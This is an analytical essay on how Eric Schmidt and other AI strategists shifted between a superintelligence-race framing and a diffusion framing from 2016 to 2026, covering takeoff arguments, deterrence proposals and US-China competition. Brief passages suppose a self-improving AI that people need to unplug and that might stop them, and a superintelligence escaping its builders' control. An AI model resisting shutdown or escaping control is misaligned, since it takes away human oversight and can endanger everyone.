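# How prominent AI strategists moved between a superintelligence race and wider use of existing AI, 2016 to 2026

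## Two ways of describing what is at stake in AI

In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, co-published *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper called superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, the most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb, and proposed that states deter one another from trying to monopolise it. On 19 August Schmidt and Selina Xu, a researcher in his office, published a New York Times essay titled "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.", urging wider use of the AI that already exists. In the opening, quoted by the blog New Savanna (2025), they call it uncertain how soon human-level AI will come. Other well-known writers on AI and national power made similar moves, and it is not obvious whether they had changed their views or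 were just writing about a different subject.

Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and co-founded the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*). He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government from 2018 to 2021. His views therefore reach people who write policy as well as people who build AI.

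Schmidt was already arguing against a headlong race when he wrote about superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reported the March strategy as a warning against a government-backed, Manhattan Project-style push for advanced AI. By August he had shifted his focus from superintelligence to wider use of existing AI, but he had not turned from a hawk into a dove.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Authors define it differently, and one with a less demanding definition can expect AGI sooner while predicting the same course of events. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better successors with little human help, which then do the same. An author's timeline is an estimate of when AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement will arrive. Diffusion is the spread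 of a technology into everyday use across firms, public services and households.

Writers who adopt the superintelligence framing hold that superintelligence is near, and that the balance of power will depend on who reaches it first or is stopped from doing so. Writers who adopt the diffusion framing hold that national advantage comes mainly from how widely and well a country uses AI, and much less from who builds the strongest model. Belief here means the probability a writer gives to a claim, and emphasis means what a text puts first and recommends. Under either framing, a writer's emphasis can change from one text to the next without a change in belief.

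### From self-improvement to a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the superintelligence framing its best-known theoretical basis in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom began with speed. On his account, the rate at which a system's intelligence (I) grows equals the optimisation power (O) that goes into improving it, roughly the amount of skilled effort, divided by its recalcitrance (R), roughly how hard it is to improve further:

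dI/dt = O / R

While people are improving the system, optimization power (O) depends on how many of them there are and how good they are. Once the system does most of the work on its own successors, O rises with the system's intelligence (I). If O is proportional to I and recalcitrance (R) stays constant, the equation gives exponential growth. If R also rises in proportion to I, because researchers find the easy gains first, the two effects cancel and progress is steady. Self-improvement therefore produces an explosion only if recalcitrance stays fairly low over the range that matters. In 2014 Bostrom could offer reasons to expect this, but no measurements.

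Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more concrete version of the step, which they call an intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, which amounts to the labour of a million researchers. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, they point out, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The assumed speedup is presumably so small because extra researchers do not speed up everything. Some experiments, for example, have to wait for chips.

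When AI capability grows fast, a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. If one project is six months behind another on the same path and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Bostrom therefore tied the outcome to the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He thought that the leader would probably finish a takeoff of hours or days before anyone else had begun, and that several projects would probably go through a takeoff of decades at the same time. A takeoff of months or years could have either result. Spies, departing employees and published research also affect the lead, because they help a follower catch up.

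Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. The shorter phrase "decisive advantage" means something slightly weaker, a lead in AI large enough to give one state or company lasting dominance over its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two grades of dominance by whether nuclear deterrence still works. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be safe from those missiles too, perhaps because it had learned to locate every submarine and mobile launcher. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence could bring this about because it would speed up all later military invention, whereas an ordinary new weapon adds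 one item to the arsenal.

If the argument holds this far, coming second is worth very little, so a state has a reason to race if it might win and to stop the states that might if it cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and they expect similar temptations over AI. They build on this in their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which claims that states will deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage projects that attempt it.

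A sceptic can reject this argument at several steps. AI might automate most of AI research and still leave people as the bottleneck in the rest. Rivals might copy each advance within weeks. A superintelligent weapons designer would still need factories, test ranges and time, and a rival with nuclear missiles might attack before the weapons were ready. None of these objections refutes the argument, but a conclusion that needs every step is less probable than any one of them. Milder versions of the argument need weaker assumptions. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a recursion could outpace rivals even without an explosion, and a state could hardly ignore a one-in-ten chance of losing its independence. The argument can therefore matter even to people who think its conclusion unlikely, which helps to explain why people who recommend other strategies still include it in their writing.

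### Why a technology's inventor may not be its winner

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University's Elliott School, gave the diffusion framing its main historical argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding focuses on which state put a breakthrough to use across its whole economy, while earlier theorists focused on which state made it. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) identified the book's central claim as the idea that broad adoption of general-purpose technologies, rather than dominance in a few "leading" industries, determines which nations rise. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, keep improving, have uses in many sectors and lead to further inventions in each of them.

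Ding illustrates this with the United States, which overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy between about 1870 and 1914. He attributes its rise to the wide use of machine tools, whose benefits took decades to arrive. The usual explanation is new industries such as steel, chemicals and electrical equipment, but Germany was formidable in those too, and its firms dominated the world market in synthetic dyes. Machines that cut metal to the same shape every time made interchangeable parts possible, and the technique spread from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. British engineers had pioneered many of the tools, so invention cannot explain the American lead. The United States had a large supply of competent mechanical engineers, trained at its land-grant colleges and technical institutes, and shared standards for things like screw threads, which let a method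 that worked in one trade move into the next.

Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the education, training and professional standards that widen the pool of people able to apply a general-purpose technology. Applied to AI, the theory shifts the focus from the few hundred researchers at the frontier to the many thousands of ordinary engineers who can make a model useful in a hospital or a port. Ding judged the United States better placed than China on this measure, contrary to the common fear that China was about to win.

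The history is a limited guide. Ding studies only three industrial revolutions and explains long-run economic leadership, whereas Bostrom's argument concerns a sudden break. Earlier machines, such as the lathe, also did not design their successors. If AI comes to do so, the precedents will be less informative, though how much less depends on whether the obstacles to using AI lie inside the technology or outside it.

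Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, place the obstacles outside the technology itself. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, divides progress into four processes. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises. Each process has its own speed limit, so a leap in methods does not by itself speed up the other three. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean "minor". They expect transformative effects to take decades.

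One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and that information was missing before anyone had made the diagnosis. Such errors are hard to find before deployment, which is one reason hospitals and regulators move slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should.

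Habit and organisation slow adoption even where nobody's life is at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David's study of electrification, in which productivity gains did not appear in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which required new buildings, new hiring and a new division of authority on the floor. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now dated, but the distinction between having used a tool and relying on it is still useful.

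Unlike Ding's book, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly excludes military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis of its own. That is reasonable for an essay on the economy and safety, but it leaves the most alarming part of the superintelligence framing unanswered. Someone who accepts everything they write about hospitals and factories can still worry about a cyberweapon, because it can do harm without its victims changing how they work.

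The other side mainly objects to the claim that AI will spread slowly. In the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate AI research and superintelligence follows quickly. The group's later reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, denied both that advanced AI would diffuse slowly and that strict speed limits govern its progress. The two sides seem to disagree most about who does the adapting, a question the history of electricity cannot settle. The spread of electricity depended on people redesigning factories, but an AI that learns a new job as well as a good employee could do much of the redesigning itself, and a firm might take it on about as easily as it hires. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no laboratory can produce such a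 system alone, because it would have to learn from the real world, and only as fast as the real world allows.

### Holding both views at once

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if we separate the date of superintelligence from its consequences. Someone may think that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage but will not arrive for 25 years. In the meantime, a government might do best to follow Ding's advice, since the revenue, engineers and chips that come with wide use would also help in any later contest. Someone with this view could spend years writing essays in favor of diffusion without doubting Bostrom's argument.

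Conversely, AI could soon start improving itself without giving anyone a decisive advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect recursive self-improvement soon, but in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they maintain that their thesis would survive it, because an AI cannot remove external limits by improving its own technical design. They concede that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. They also give a warning relevant to the timing of Schmidt's essay. Interest in their view had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many people, which they thought was a poor reason to agree with them. They predict slow effects even from fast-improving models, so a release should not change anyone's view much, whether it is weak or strong.

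The best evidence that the two framings are compatible is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which members of both teams set out their agreements in November 2025. They define "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud", systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans and do virtually everything humans can do, faster and cheaper. Both teams agree that before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology and spreads gradually, and that if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal. They also agree that diffusion is generally good. They disagree mostly about when strong AGI will arrive. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median years of 2030, 2035 and 2033, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it any time soon. In April, the same three had given 2028, 2031 and 2031. Their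 medians thus moved two to four years later in seven months, but none of them gave up the superintelligence framing.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in the September guide that anyone who mixes their worldview with that of *AI 2027* risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge". The warning is fair against a writer who claims both that outside limits will always hold AI back and that the first laboratory to automate research will take everything. It has less force against a writer who says that the limits hold until some threshold and then fail, which is roughly what the team behind *AI 2027* signed two months later. Readers can also accept only part of the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that many find it useful on economics but remain unconvinced on safety.

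The title, opening and central proposal of Schmidt's March text with Hendrycks and colleagues all concern superintelligence, though among their recommendations they also write that successful AI adoption "will be a determining factor in national strength", which is consistent with Ding's view. By August Schmidt was giving wider use of AI more weight than superintelligence, but wider use was not a new idea for him.

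Believing that superintelligence would be decisive also does not commit a writer to racing for it, so a writer can stop supporting a race without giving up that belief. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that a rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage but still favours deterrence and cooperation, partly because mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a race speeds them up. It concedes that deterrence risks military escalation. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring an enormous advantage still has good reason to oppose a race if they fear that the winner will lose control of the system or that the loser will bomb the data centre.

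### Five questions to put to a text

A label such as "superintelligence hawk" hides most of these differences. Five narrower questions bring them out.

1. How soon? The answer needs a date or a range, and also an object, since AGI in three years and superintelligence in three years are very different forecasts. It matters too whose forecast it is. Schmidt often describes what he calls the San Francisco consensus, the belief among AI builders that self-improving AI and superintelligence are a few years away. To report that belief is not yet to share it.

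2. How decisive? At one end stands Bostrom's world domination, and at the other an ordinary commercial lead that rivals erode within a few years. Many texts use the vocabulary of the first while giving evidence only for the second.

3. What is the bottleneck? If frontier capability holds a country back, the remedies are chips, electricity and research talent. If use holds it back, they are training, procurement and the patient rebuilding of organisations. The two lists overlap, most obviously on computing power, so a call for more data centres settles little about which framing its author holds.

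4. What is China doing? A China that is sprinting towards superintelligence makes the race argument urgent. A China that is putting existing AI into factories, clinics and government offices, the aim of its state programme known as the AI+ initiative, makes the diffusion argument urgent. An American strategist may change emphasis because of what Beijing does, without any news about the technology.

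5. What should be done? The options include racing, deterring, cooperating, restricting exports and spreading the technology at home, and most strategists want several at once. The order in which they put them has consequences. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, warned that a belief in imminent superintelligence could push US restrictions on chip sales to China towards extremes whose benefits might not justify the cost.

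The first four questions are about what an author believes and the fifth is about what the author recommends, so a change in the fifth answer is hard to interpret without knowing the other four. For example, a writer who concludes that China is concentrating on its factories may start urging Americans to do the same without changing when he expects superintelligence.

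## 2016 to 2024: superintelligence moves from distraction to strategic prize

In June 2016, Schmidt treated superintelligence as a distraction, almost nine years before he called it the most precarious development since the nuclear bomb. He was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose program AlphaGo had recently beaten the human champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. He had worked on self-driving cars with Sebastian Thrun, who chaired the online education company Udacity. In *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidt and Thrun (2016) allowed that doomsday scenarios deserved some thought, but wrote that their excitement about AI far outweighed "the hypothetical, long-term concerns".

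Their main reason was that AI at the time did well only at narrow, repetitive tasks, and only after training on many examples. They also noted that people once feared that the Kodak camera would destroy art and that electricity was too dangerous to use, and that these fears faded once millions of people used them. They cited safety research at Google and elsewhere too, including work on how people could interrupt an AI system whenever they needed to.

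This was a fair description of AI in 2016, since AlphaGo could only play Go. But neither it nor the comparison with cameras and electricity was an answer to Bostrom, whose book was about systems that did not exist yet.

Schmidt and Thrun present progress outside Silicon Valley as good news and praise Google for giving away TensorFlow, its software for building AI. They mention no rival country, so the essay fits neither framing. Its list of things AI already did, from fraud detection to farming, has something in common with Schmidt's writing of August 2025, but in 2016 he did not suggest that America would lose anything if other countries used AI in the same ways.

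### What Schmidt admitted in 2017

In February 2017 Schmidt told a security conference in San Francisco that he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI. He was referring to doubts from his years running Google, according to Hackett (2017) in *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt*, and was not retracting the essay with Thrun. He had thought that machine learning would not scale, and that it would remain a set of specialised tools rather than become flexible like a human mind. A 2012 Google experiment changed his mind, when a neural network running on thousands of processors learned to recognise cats in images from YouTube.

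So Schmidt had given up those doubts years before he wrote the essay, but he conceded nothing about superintelligence. In Hackett's paraphrase, he still put general AI decades away, and he described apocalyptic scenarios as important philosophical questions that "we're not facing right now". He offered to stake his reputation that the real story of the next five years would be AI's benefits, such as fewer traffic accidents and better diagnoses.

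Schmidt's public admission that he had underestimated machine learning may still have affected his later views, because it gave him a reason to revise his forecasts quickly if the technology improved faster than he expected. This is a guess about his psychology, and nothing he said in 2017 confirms it.

### Warnings about China without superintelligence

By November 2017, Schmidt was describing China as a rival in AI. He now also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, and he spoke that month at a summit held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. China's government had published a national AI plan that summer, and Schmidt gave the audience its timetable, in which China would catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030.

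The press reported this as Schmidt's own forecast, most plainly in the headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he attributed the dates to the Chinese government. When an audience member pressed him for his own estimate, he said he assumed the American lead would last for the next five years but shrink fast, and that the two countries might be roughly level by the end of that period. He found it hard to see how China could pass the United States in that time. Later in the session, a State Department official told Schmidt that he had said China would be ahead by 2020, and Schmidt did not correct the claim.

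Schmidt had not changed his view of superintelligence. When a questioner imagined one country's superintelligence fighting another's, he said the idea belonged in "the movie department". He said nobody was building such systems, and although some people thought they would eventually be possible, they would certainly not arrive in the next few years.

Schmidt therefore wanted a national strategy, more public money for basic research, and visas for foreign computer scientists, including Iranians, whom he said he wanted working for Google. Much of the rest of his talk was about using existing technology. Soldiers spent hours watching scenes in which nothing changed, a job he thought computers did better. Others typed data from one screen into another because the two systems could not exchange it. He told the audience that many of the gains lay in making existing staff more effective. This is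 close to the diffusion framing, with the armed forces as the organisation that has to adapt.

He also doubted that the United States could keep the technology from others. Too many people understood the mathematics, he said, and AI had no "fissile material" whose supply a government could restrict.

Over the next three years Schmidt's language about China became more urgent, but the object of the contest stayed the same. In August 2020 he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?*, an essay that used the language of a race (Allison and Schmidt, 2020). They feared that China would overtake the United States "in applying AI" over the coming decade, and thought the United States could and must win. They also raised the dangers of an unconstrained arms race.

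Schmidt had a financial interest in these warnings. Fortune (2020) reported that he had a huge holding in Alphabet and had invested in AI start-ups, and that he and some politicians appeared to be stoking fear of China to get more public money for AI. This conflict of interest does not settle whether he believed what he said. The alarm was also not limited to people with Alphabet shares. Martijn Rasser of CNAS called for $25 billion a year in federal AI research spending by 2025, when the White House planned to spend $2 billion a year on non-military research by 2022.

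### How much the national security commission said about AGI

Schmidt's most influential work of these years was the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), published in March 2021. He chaired the commission and signed the report's covering letter. But according to the *Preface*, Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 members, who reached consensus on the text, so no single sentence in it can count as Schmidt's personal forecast.

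The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* does not mention AGI. It warns that China could surpass the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade, and then sets out what to do:

- **Talent.** The shortage of digital experts was the greatest obstacle to making the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025. The remedies included a new academy for digital public servants, a civilian reserve corps and easier immigration for skilled workers.
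- **Chips.** The United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced microelectronics, and rebuild its own manufacturing.
- **Research.** Non-defence federal spending on AI research should double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.
- **Government adoption.** The armed forces should lay the foundations for widespread use of AI by 2025, with shared digital infrastructure and faster purchasing.

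The covering letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, does not mention AGI either. Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, put leadership, talent, hardware and investment first, and suggested perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories. They wrote that the commission's business leaders were most frustrated by slow progress in government, because these leaders knew that large institutions could adopt AI. VentureBeat reported that Schmidt summarised the message at the launch as more money, more talent and stronger leadership.

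The technology chapter does discuss AGI, most fully in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), which gives it one paragraph, the last of five on where research was heading. The draft described AGI as a goal of some researchers and said that more general AI would have an enormous economic, social and security impact. It judged that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but still urged the United States to work towards such systems. The corresponding chapter of the final report, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, also has a passage on more general AI, but its larger theme is that the world had entered "the age of deployed AI", in which the question was what the technology could do for people.

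The draft also described employing AI as "a slog even after the science is settled", and said many of the most important effects would come from working out how to use existing algorithms, some of them more than ten years old. This is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's view in 2025. The draft concluded that the advantage would go to whoever turned AI developments into applications first.

However, the commission wrote in one line of the final summary's conclusion that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". This is similar to the decisive-advantage argument but weaker, because the commission did not claim that an early lead would become permanent.

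In 2017 Schmidt had publicly doubted that export controls could work, but his commission now recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate controls on the equipment for making advanced chips. The recommendation implied that AI, like nuclear weapons, depended on a physical input that governments could restrict. The change did not require a belief in superintelligence, because a country that depends on one plant off the Chinese coast for most of its best chips has reason enough to think about supply.

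In 2021, critics of the commission's report complained of an arms race, not of science fiction. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* compared the commission's warnings to Cold War alarms about a "gap" with the Soviet Union, and objected that the money could have gone to medical research or the climate. The complaint is evidence that readers could object to nearly everything about the race without having to discuss AGI.

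Schmidt made similar arguments under his own name. In an August 2021 column, *The AI revolution and strategic competition with China*, he called on democracies to stand up for their values while China used AI to build a new form of authoritarianism. The column, which The Wire China also carried, opened by predicting that successful adoption of AI would drive economies and determine which countries set the rules for the coming century. The wording closely follows a sentence in the commission's January draft. A year later, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he recommended that the United States selectively separate its technology from China's and that the two rivals explore limits on AI capabilities even as they competed.

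### Two books on either side of ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger model GPT-4 four months later. A single model could now write essays, pass professional exams and produce working code, which made it harder to describe AI as a collection of narrow tools. Schmidt published books with the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger both before and after these releases.

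*The Age of AI*, published in November 2021, had the MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher as its third author. Its leading examples were a chess program, an antibiotic found with machine learning, and GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT. The three authors reported that scientists and philosophers disagreed about whether AGI was even possible. On security, they mostly discussed AI in cyber operations and in conventional and nuclear forces, and the difficulty of deterring or limiting a weapon that an adversary cannot see or count. They wanted the major powers to start talking about limits before a crisis forced them to.

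*Genesis*, published in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death, treats the arrival of superintelligence as something states must prepare for, though it sets no firm date. The third author this time was Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. They went much further than the earlier book on the advantage superintelligence could bring. They reasoned that whoever first controlled one would probably want to stop anyone else from getting one, and could use it to undermine a competing programme without going to war. Rivals would foresee this and might act first. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, because the steps each side takes to protect itself look like threats to the other. The same reasoning leads fairly directly to the deterrence proposal that Schmidt published four months later.

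*Genesis* proposed a more philosophical remedy, which was much vaguer than the commission's budget figures. It expressed the hope that people could teach machines human morality, including its unwritten parts, and offered a definition of human dignity as a starting point.

Both books have several authors, and Kissinger had his own reasons to see AI as the start of a new nuclear age. But Schmidt spoke in similar terms on his own. At the Princeton launch of *Genesis*, he told students that the opportunities and challenges of AI were "inconceivably large" (Princeton University, *Eric Schmidt ’76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation*, 2024). In December he told ABC that someone would eventually tell a computer to learn everything and do everything, and that once a system could improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt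 warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, 2024). He added that people would have to make sure the system could not stop them from doing so.

The remark is conditional and, as Confino reported it, has no date. He did not say that companies should stop building such systems, and in the same interview he looked forward to everyone on earth having a polymath in their pocket. But in 2016 he and Thrun had cited research on interrupting AI systems as a reason to relax, and now he was worried about the off switch. His view of regulation had also changed. In 2017 he had told the CNAS audience that he did not know what a government would regulate, and now he thought that governments had a role and that technologists should not decide alone.

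The day after the broadcast, Schmidt published a column titled "We Need Energy for AI, and AI for Energy." Project Syndicate's *Eric Schmidt*, an index of his columns there, describes it as explaining how the United States could secure the power for the next technological revolution. Wanting someone ready to unplug AI is compatible with wanting more electricity for it, but people who saw only the interview would have had a different idea of what worried him than people who read only the column.

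Much of the shift on timing was probably a change of belief. Schmidt put general AI decades away in 2017, and his commission's draft did the same in 2021. *Genesis* does not replace those decades with a number, but Schmidt and his co-authors would hardly have described the strategic crisis before the first superintelligence in such detail if they thought it was generations away. Plenty of new evidence had also appeared between the two books, and Schmidt, who had once doubted that machine learning would generalise, had now seen it do so.

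### Aschenbrenner and the call for a Manhattan Project

The most influential statement of the superintelligence framing in 2024 came from Leopold Aschenbrenner rather than Schmidt, who was not leading this turn. Aschenbrenner was a young researcher who had left OpenAI that spring and was starting an investment firm focused on AGI. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about 165 pages long.

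Aschenbrenner thought AGI, by which he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He based this on extending existing trends. The computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were worth about the same again. Together they amounted to a roughly tenfold increase each year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He added gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a chatbot use tools and work on a problem for longer. By his estimate, the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright secondary school pupil, and another jump of the same size would produce something like an expert colleague.

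The growth rates were reasonable readings of the data. The argument relies far too heavily on the school comparison, which infers what job a model could do from an amount of computation. GPT-4 was already better than most adults at some tasks and worse than a child at others, so nobody could say with confidence what another jump of that kind would do.

He then argued that many millions of automated researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which would bring superintelligence by the end of the decade. He considered the objection that experiments would still have to wait for chips, and answered that automated researchers would choose and run experiments far more efficiently, so the chip shortage would slow the process but not stop it.

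Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive military advantage was the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition destroyed one of the world's largest armies with very few losses of its own. He credited a technological lead of two or three decades. He argued that if superintelligence compressed decades of military invention into years, a lead of a year or two, or even of months, could be as decisive. He therefore wanted the laboratories protected against Chinese spies and the largest data centres built in America. He also expected the government to take charge of a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028. This was partly a proposal and partly a prediction, since he did not believe any government would leave superintelligence to a start-up. In October Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also proposed that democracies secure a lead in powerful AI, in an essay mainly about the technology's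 benefits.

In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 and which is separate from the commission Schmidt had chaired, brought the idea to Congress. The Washington Times (2024) reported that its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for what they needed. It gave no date for AGI in the recommendation. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. By most definitions, the second part of that describes superintelligence.

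The commissioners offered little explanation of how AGI would help the United States beyond the analogy to the Manhattan Project. That project produced the first atomic bombs, so the comparison implies a secret programme, a single product and an overwhelming advantage for whoever gets it first. It was not obvious in 2024 that any of these would apply to AI. The commissioners also asked for an inquiry into safety certificates for consumer goods from China, but their recommendations did not mention AI safety.

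Three years earlier, Schmidt's commission, NSCAI, had written that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". It compared AI to electricity instead, quoting Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields". A field of fields has no finishing line, and a country can lead in one part of it and trail in another. The rivalry with China, the appeals to wartime or Cold War mobilisation and the demand for public money were all in place by 2021. Strategists writing in 2024 added AGI as the finishing line, which gave the race a single thing to win.

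Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, quickly opposed the proposal. He accused the commission of scientific fraud for implying that people could control AGI. He recommended "Tool AI" instead, systems that would strengthen American industry, science, education, healthcare and defence without taking control from people. This sounds like the diffusion framing, and its policies would overlap with Ding's, but Tegmark's reason was that he thought AGI too dangerous to race for. Someone who simply thought AGI was too far away could support the same policies.

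### How far behind China was

Schmidt's assessment of China also changed sharply in 2024. In an earlier Bloomberg interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*, he put the United States two or three years ahead, "which in my world is an eternity". In November, while promoting *Genesis* on Bloomberg, he said he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind, but "I'm now wrong" (transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*). He said Chinese companies had released language models in the past few weeks that rivalled the best American ones, which he had never thought possible. He named Alibaba's Qwen and another that the transcript spells "Hongyong", almost certainly Tencent's Hunyuan, and concluded that China had caught up or was very close. He repeated the point in December, according to the headline of ABC News' *Chinese AI technology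 has caught up at a ‘remarkable’ speed* (2024).

His earlier statements make this change look less like a steady trend. In 2017 he guessed that China would reach rough parity by about 2022, and in 2021 he and Work called it "an AI peer in many areas". He later put China years behind, then a few months after that judged it level. Some of this reflects a change in what he was measuring. In 2021 many people judged China by its applications, such as face recognition, but by 2024 they were judging it by large language models, where OpenAI's success had surprised Chinese companies. Throughout, he kept asking for more American investment, either to catch up with China or to protect a lead over it. That recommendation may still be right, but because it stayed the same as his estimates changed, it is little evidence of which facts persuaded him.

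Schmidt's reversal on China also complicates the superintelligence framing. If a lead of more than two years can disappear in a few months, building a frontier model first brings only a brief advantage, and a government might do better to concentrate on using whatever models exist. Those who expect recursive self-improvement can reply that leads will stop eroding once it starts, which makes a close race beforehand more dangerous. Schmidt's new view is compatible with both conclusions, and he drew both in 2025.

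Meanwhile, the institutions around him had taken up AGI. After the national security commission closed, Schmidt founded and chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that employed several of the commission's former staff. In September 2024, SCSP researchers published *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, which they revised that November. In it, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) wrote that many of them had been following the subject since their early days at the commission. If so, they had mostly kept it out of the commission's published priorities.

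SCSP's *AGI Memo* (January 2025) compared how well the US and Chinese governments had organised for AGI, and found that China had at least two national programmes openly aiming for it, both based in Beijing. The memo granted that "virtuoso" AGI, presumably meaning systems as capable as the most skilled people, did not exist yet, and argued that national ambitions and programmes therefore showed who was better placed to benefit. Research institutes with AGI in their mission statements are weak evidence of a national sprint, and China had many other AI programmes with more practical aims. Still, the memo's focus on AGI ambitions was a change from four years earlier, when Schmidt's commission compared the two countries by their engineers, chips and research budgets.

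## March to July 2025: a deterrence plan for superintelligence

In January 2025, just after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that America must win the AI war. Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI laboratories and the US government. Six weeks later he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco. They warned that trying to win outright could provoke attacks from America's rivals.

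The Trump administration was more inclined to race. In *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, Nolan (2025) noted that the administration had announced Stargate, a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had just said the country was at the start of a new Manhattan Project. The congressional commission had proposed such a project less than four months earlier.

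### A decisive technology with no date

Hendrycks and colleagues write that superintelligence is "now anticipated by AI researchers", but they do not forecast when it will arrive. They also call the term AGI "not very useful". They presumably expect superintelligence in less than two generations, since they ask governments to prepare a deterrence regime for it. But because the paper gives no date, Schmidt's later statements about timing cannot contradict a forecast in it.

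Hendrycks and colleagues are much more definite about the consequences. They compare a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, because it could dominate its rivals. If the state loses control, the system could endanger every state. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains. So the argument for sabotage works even if nobody knows whether people could control a superintelligence.

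### How the deterrence is supposed to work

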